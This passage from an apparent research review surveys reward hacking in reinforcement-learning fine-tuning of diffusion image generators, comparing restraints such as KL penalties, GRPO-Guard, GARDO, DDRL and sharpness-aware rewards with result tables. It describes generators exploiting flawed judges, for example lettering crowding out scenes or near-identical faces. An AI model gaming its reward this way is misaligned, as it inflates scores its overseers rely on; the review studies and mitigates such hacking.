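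Each win rate in the study may also rest on only 93 comparisons, since all seven correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 93. That would leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points on each. Even so, the results suggest that training a generator on HP alone worked better than training it on a weighted sum of all four judges, HP included, although the annotators didn't compare those two generators directly. The Pareto method beat the weighted-sum generator in 80% of comparisons, but beat the HP-only generator in only 61%.

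## How much does it help to restrain the training?

An imperfect judge does less damage if training can't exploit its errors so freely. The KL penalty is the usual restraint. In *PRDP*, a strong penalty kept held-out scores from falling, and with Flow-GRPO it preserved picture quality at the same GenEval score, though training took longer. Several newer methods also leave the judge unchanged and try to limit the damage with fewer drawbacks.

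### A limit that never applied

GRPO already limits each update by clipping the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. The upper limit applies to steps from pictures that score above average, and the lower limit to steps from pictures that score below average. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that in Flow-GRPO the ratio never rose above the upper limit, and that it often fell below the lower limit, but only at the last denoising step. Clipping therefore did not stop training from reinforcing high-scoring pictures too strongly.

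They trace this to the Gaussian noise in each step. The logarithm of the ratio varies around $-D$, where $D$ is the distance between the old and new versions of the step. Flow-DPPO uses this same distance for its limit. Because the average is negative, ratios tend to fall below 1, whatever the picture's score.

That formula doesn't fully explain the problem, because an exact probability ratio averages 1 even when its logarithm averages less than zero. Averaging the logarithm over all the numbers that make up a noisy picture would explain it. Suppose there are 65,536 numbers, and an update shifts each by 2% of the noise's standard deviation. The averaged logarithm then has a mean of −0.0002 and a standard deviation of only 0.00008. Flow-GRPO used a clipping range of 0.0001 here, so about nine in ten steps would fall below the lower limit and almost none would reach the upper one.

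GRPO-Guard corrects the ratio before clipping it:

$$\log \hat r = \sigma\,(\log r + D)$$

Adding $D$ centres the logarithm on zero, and multiplying by the noise's width $\sigma$ makes its spread more even across steps. GRPO-Guard also reweights the steps. The size of the updates varied about twentyfold between steps in Flow-GRPO and about two-and-a-half-fold with GRPO-Guard.

Wang and colleagues compare the score used in training, or proxy, with a "gold" score, the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untuned generator gets 1. The FLUX.1-dev runs use DanceGRPO, which is closely related to Flow-GRPO and starts every picture in a group from the same noise.

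| Generator and training reward | Proxy, ordinary clipping | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Gold, ordinary clipping | Gold, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
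| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard reached nearly the same proxy scores with less damage, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval run's final gold score was still well below the untuned generator's. If the gold score stands in for the true reward, that run counts as reward hacking.

In the sample pictures from the text reward, the lettering took up more and more of the image as training with ordinary clipping went on, until the scene around it had almost disappeared. *GDRO* reported the same growth in lettering. With GRPO-Guard's restraint, the pictures kept their scenes while the spelling improved.

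In the PickScore runs with ordinary clipping, the gold score rose to 1.16 even though the generator drew nearly identical faces from different seeds and distorted body proportions.

Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of pictures on the GenEval and text tasks, with GRPO-Guard set against training that used ordinary clipping and no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues report a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality, but do not claim one in how well the images matched the text, which the evaluators also judged. The comparison doesn't show whether people prefer GRPO-Guard's pictures to those from the untuned generator or from one trained with a KL penalty. GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate, which may account for part of the difference.

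### Penalising only suspicious pictures

He et al. object that an ordinary KL penalty applies to every picture, including those that deserve their high scores. If the reference model almost never draws ten objects correctly, the penalty discourages correct pictures of ten objects just because they are unusual.

Their counting experiment supports this up to a point. A generator trained on one to nine objects with a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.04$) drew ten objects correctly 9% of the time, compared with 27% with a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) and 28% with none. Only the strong penalty seriously hurt performance on the new number. On the trained numbers, even the weaker penalty cut accuracy from 77% to 56% after the same number of training steps.

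GARDO instead starts by penalising only about 10% of the pictures. To choose them, it compares each picture's rank under the training judge with its ranks under two others, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose a picture beats 90% of its batch on text accuracy, the training reward, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is 0.90 minus the average of the other two, or 0.65. The KL penalty applies only to the pictures with the highest suspicion scores, so training can still pursue higher rewards on the rest.

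The second change is to the reference model. GARDO replaces it with a copy of the current generator after at most 100 steps, or sooner if the generator has moved past a set distance. This keeps an outdated reference from holding the generator back, but it also weakens the restraint. If the penalty applied to every picture and each round of training reached its ideal end point, the result after $n$ rounds would be

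$$p^{(n)}(x|c) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{n\, r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

Twenty rounds at $\beta = 0.04$ would therefore end in the same place as one round at $\beta = 0.002$. Real rounds are too short to reach their end points, but the restraint still doesn't tie the model to a fixed reference. Over a long run, GARDO relies heavily on the other two judges to pick out the right pictures.

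The last part rewards variety. The program uses features from the image model DINOv3 to measure how far each picture is from its nearest neighbour in the group, then multiplies positive advantages by that distance. Two pictures that each have an advantage of 1.2, with distances of 0.1 and 0.3, would end up with advantages of 0.12 and 0.36. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad picture gets no credit for being unusual.

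The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. The run with a KL penalty on every picture also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Leaving out that division without adding a penalty raised HPSv3 only slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
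| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety reward | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of unpenalised training and recovered most of the HPSv3 score that such training lost, but the ordinary penalty kept the HPSv3 score higher. PickScore and HPSv3 are the fairest checks here, because GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to choose which pictures to penalise, although He and colleagues list those two as unseen tests as well.

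The variety reward worked less well with another training method, DiffusionNFT. With that method, GARDO raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but variety fell to 14.57, a third below the untuned generator's level. Without a penalty, variety fell further, to 11.78.

### When the reference model is no guide

A KL penalty compares the tuned generator with the reference model on pictures that the tuned generator draws. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a weakness, because training leads the generator towards unusual half-finished pictures, where the reference model had little training and its predictions are unreliable. When they tuned a video generator with a strong penalty, the measured divergence stayed stable, but noisy textures appeared in later videos.

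Their method, DDRL, drops the comparison and mixes reward training with ordinary diffusion training on a fixed set of pictures or videos. The loss rises if the generator gets worse at denoising this material. In theory, if the fixed set comes from the reference model, the ideal end point is the same $p^*$ as with a KL penalty, but DDRL changes how reliably training is held to it.

Most of the tests used video, but one used DDRL to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the text reward, with the untuned generator's own pictures as the fixed set. The text score rose from 0.57 to 0.82, slightly below Flow-GRPO's 0.85. ImageReward stayed level at 1.14, while Flow-GRPO's fell from 1.13 to 1.03. In a human vote on the images, which didn't include the untuned generator, DDRL's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 22 percentage points against Flow-GRPO and by 53 against DanceGRPO.

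Ye and colleagues also suggest treating a rise in a tuned generator's ordinary diffusion loss as a warning sign, since it can be measured without human raters. In their experience, most of the generator's outputs showed reward hacking once this loss had risen by more than 10%.

### Making tiny changes worthless

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which a barely visible change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A generator that trains on the reward's gradient can learn to add such changes to its pictures. Their remedy is to give each picture the lowest score found within a small distance $\rho$ of it:

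$$\tilde r(x, c) = \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} r(x + \delta, c) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\lVert \nabla_x r \rVert},\; c\right)$$

Searching every nearby picture would be impossible, so the program changes the picture slightly in the direction that lowers its score fastest. Suppose this change lowers picture A's score from 0.30 to 0.22 and picture B's from 0.28 to 0.27. Ordinary training favours A, but training on the smoothed reward favours B because its score is higher after the change. The full method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights, so that a high score can't depend on one exact setting of them.

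To test the diagnosis, Kim and Sim tracked how steeply the reward fell around the generator's pictures during a DRaFT run on HPSv2. Steeper falls correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). The steepness and the scores could both change just because training goes on longer, so the correlations are consistent with the diagnosis but don't establish it.

They then added smoothing to four gradient-based methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, again training on HPSv2. These are the results for two of those methods on the HPSv2 benchmark's prompts.

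| Training | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, smoothed | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.84 |
| DRTune, smoothed | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.90 |

Smoothing raised the trained score as well as the held-out ones, which is unusual for a restraint and suggests that smoothing works partly by making training more effective. AlignProp had barely improved the reward it was trained on in this set-up, so it had a lot of room to improve. DRTune had already raised all three scores, and smoothing added almost nothing to its PickScore.

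Smoothing didn't reliably keep the generator close to its starting point, either. With smoothing, a measure of how far a set of pictures had moved from the original generator's fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but rose from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. A study with 17 human raters supported the method, though Kim and Sim describe the study as too small for firm conclusions.

### An earlier explanation: steps and first impressions

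In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attributed overoptimization to two biases in the training itself. The first comes from giving every denoising step the finished picture's score, as DDPO does. Their method, TDPO, trains a small network called a critic to predict the final score from the half-finished picture. Each step's reward is the actual final score minus the critic's prediction at that step. If a picture ends at 7.0 and the critic predicted 5.5 at an early step and 6.9 at a late one, the early step gets 1.5 and the late one 0.1.

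*Explore or Converge?* (2026) similarly argues that repeating the same reward at consecutive steps encourages shortcuts such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns.

The second bias is a tendency to learn too much from early experience. An extended version called TDPO-R resets the critic's active neurons, the ones that respond to its inputs, every ten rounds. Resetting the inactive neurons or all neurons made reward hacking worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that inactive neurons protect against overoptimisation and that active ones carry the bias. The experiment shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation, since resetting all neurons should also have erased what the critic learned early.

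In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, TDPO and TDPO-R kept higher held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp at the same level of training reward. Comparing the methods at equal reward prevents a slow one from looking safe simply because it has learned less. Resetting neurons in TDPO worked better than adding a KL penalty to it.

In sample pictures with aesthetic scores of about 7, AlignProp's all had the same painting style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO's pictures varied more and better matched four unfamiliar prompts, including "Four wolves in the park", but four prompts are too few to show that the method preserves counting or position.

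### Rewarding a whole set of pictures

The judges in all these methods still score one picture at a time. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (ICML, 2026), Li, Xu and colleagues instead reward groups of pictures for making a larger collection more like real photographs.

The program generates 5,000 pictures, replaces 50 of them with new ones of the same classes, and calculates the FID between the updated collection and real images. A lower FID means a closer match and earns a higher reward, which the 50 new pictures share. If the new pictures all look alike, the collection becomes less varied than the real images and the reward usually falls.

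In the main experiments, the generator, SiT, drew pictures from the class labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rather than from written prompts. Training with the new reward lowered its FID from 8.30 to 5.77. A distance based on a different network, DINOv2, also fell, from 230.4 to 164.9, so the improvement wasn't specific to the features that FID uses. Training SiT on ImageReward instead, with captions such as "an image of" followed by the class name, raised FID to 34.26 and filled the pictures with similar rainbow patterns.

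FID also doesn't measure whether each picture matches its request. If the generator drew cats for "dog" and dogs for "cat", a balanced collection would contain the same pictures and get the same FID. A text-to-image version would need another reward for prompt following. The gain also depended on the sampler, and FID barely improved with the deterministic one that people normally use.

Other work pursues the same goal. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) gives each picture its own reward by estimating how that picture would change FID. *TMPO* (2026) trains the generator to produce pictures in proportion to their rewards, instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones.

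### What each restraint preserves, and its price

Three of these methods and an ordinary KL penalty have results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on the text reward. The table gives each method's final text score and how its other scores changed from those of the untuned generator.

| Training | Text score | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint, Wang and colleagues | 0.94 | −0.7 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
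| GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | −0.2 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| No restraint, He and colleagues | 0.93 | −0.6 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.86 | +0.1 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 0.0 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| DDRL | 0.82 | 0.0 | +0.01 | – |

The two unrestrained runs did almost the same damage, so a rough comparison between the papers is reasonable. GRPO-Guard, GARDO and the KL penalty all kept the GenEval score at its original level, so they preserved counting, colour and position as well as appearance. DDRL preserved general picture quality, but its nearly unchanged CLIP score is weak evidence about composition. The evidence for sharpness-aware tuning is mainly preference scores, and the evidence for distribution-wise rewards covers only realism and variety.

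Hacking was harder to restrain when GenEval itself was the reward. GRPO-Guard's PickScore ended 0.6 below the untuned generator's, a gap that predicts people would choose the untuned generator's picture 65% of the time. GARDO's ended only 0.06 below. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds that hacking is usually more severe with rule-based rewards, where backgrounds become simple or disappear.

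A KL penalty slows learning. The penalised DiffusionNFT run by He and colleagues reached 0.72 on GenEval after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, while GARDO reached 0.95 in 400. A penalised run may catch up eventually, as Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO runs nearly did, so a lower score after a fixed number of steps can exaggerate the penalty's harm. *iADD* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing variety at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed level of variety. In its experiments, a KL penalty made training more robust to hacking but didn't match the paper's own method run without a KL penalty.

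GRPO-Guard probably adds the least overhead, because it only changes a calculation that GRPO already makes. GARDO needs two extra judges and an image model to measure variety. At about 49 seconds per step on eight GPUs, its 2,000-step run would take roughly 27 hours, although much of that time would go to generating and scoring pictures even without GARDO. DDRL doesn't have to keep a reference model in memory, but it needs a suitable set of pictures. Sharpness-aware tuning requires an extra gradient calculation at each step, and the paper doesn't report how much time this adds. The best distribution-wise run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs.

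### What a restraint can't add

A reward model that scores only beauty gives equally pretty pictures the same reward, whether they show three giraffes or four, so training leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model.

In the earlier invented example, training on beauty cut the share of faithful pictures from 30% to as little as 12.5%. A strong enough KL penalty could bring the share back to 30%, but not above it. If faithful pictures had been prettier, training would have raised their share, and the penalty would have limited that improvement too.

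The newer restraints have similar limits. GARDO's extra judges can't flag a missing giraffe if they also overlook it. Smoothing removes the benefit of tiny changes to a picture, but a picture of three giraffes still shows three after such a change, so its score may not fall. Better clipping only limits how fast training follows the judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO-Guard can't eliminate hacking that comes from the reward model itself, and suggest larger reward models, which would make training slower and more expensive.

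DDRL could teach the generator to count if its fixed set contained real pictures with captions that gave the right numbers. The improvement would come from these new examples, which supply the information that the reward leaves out.
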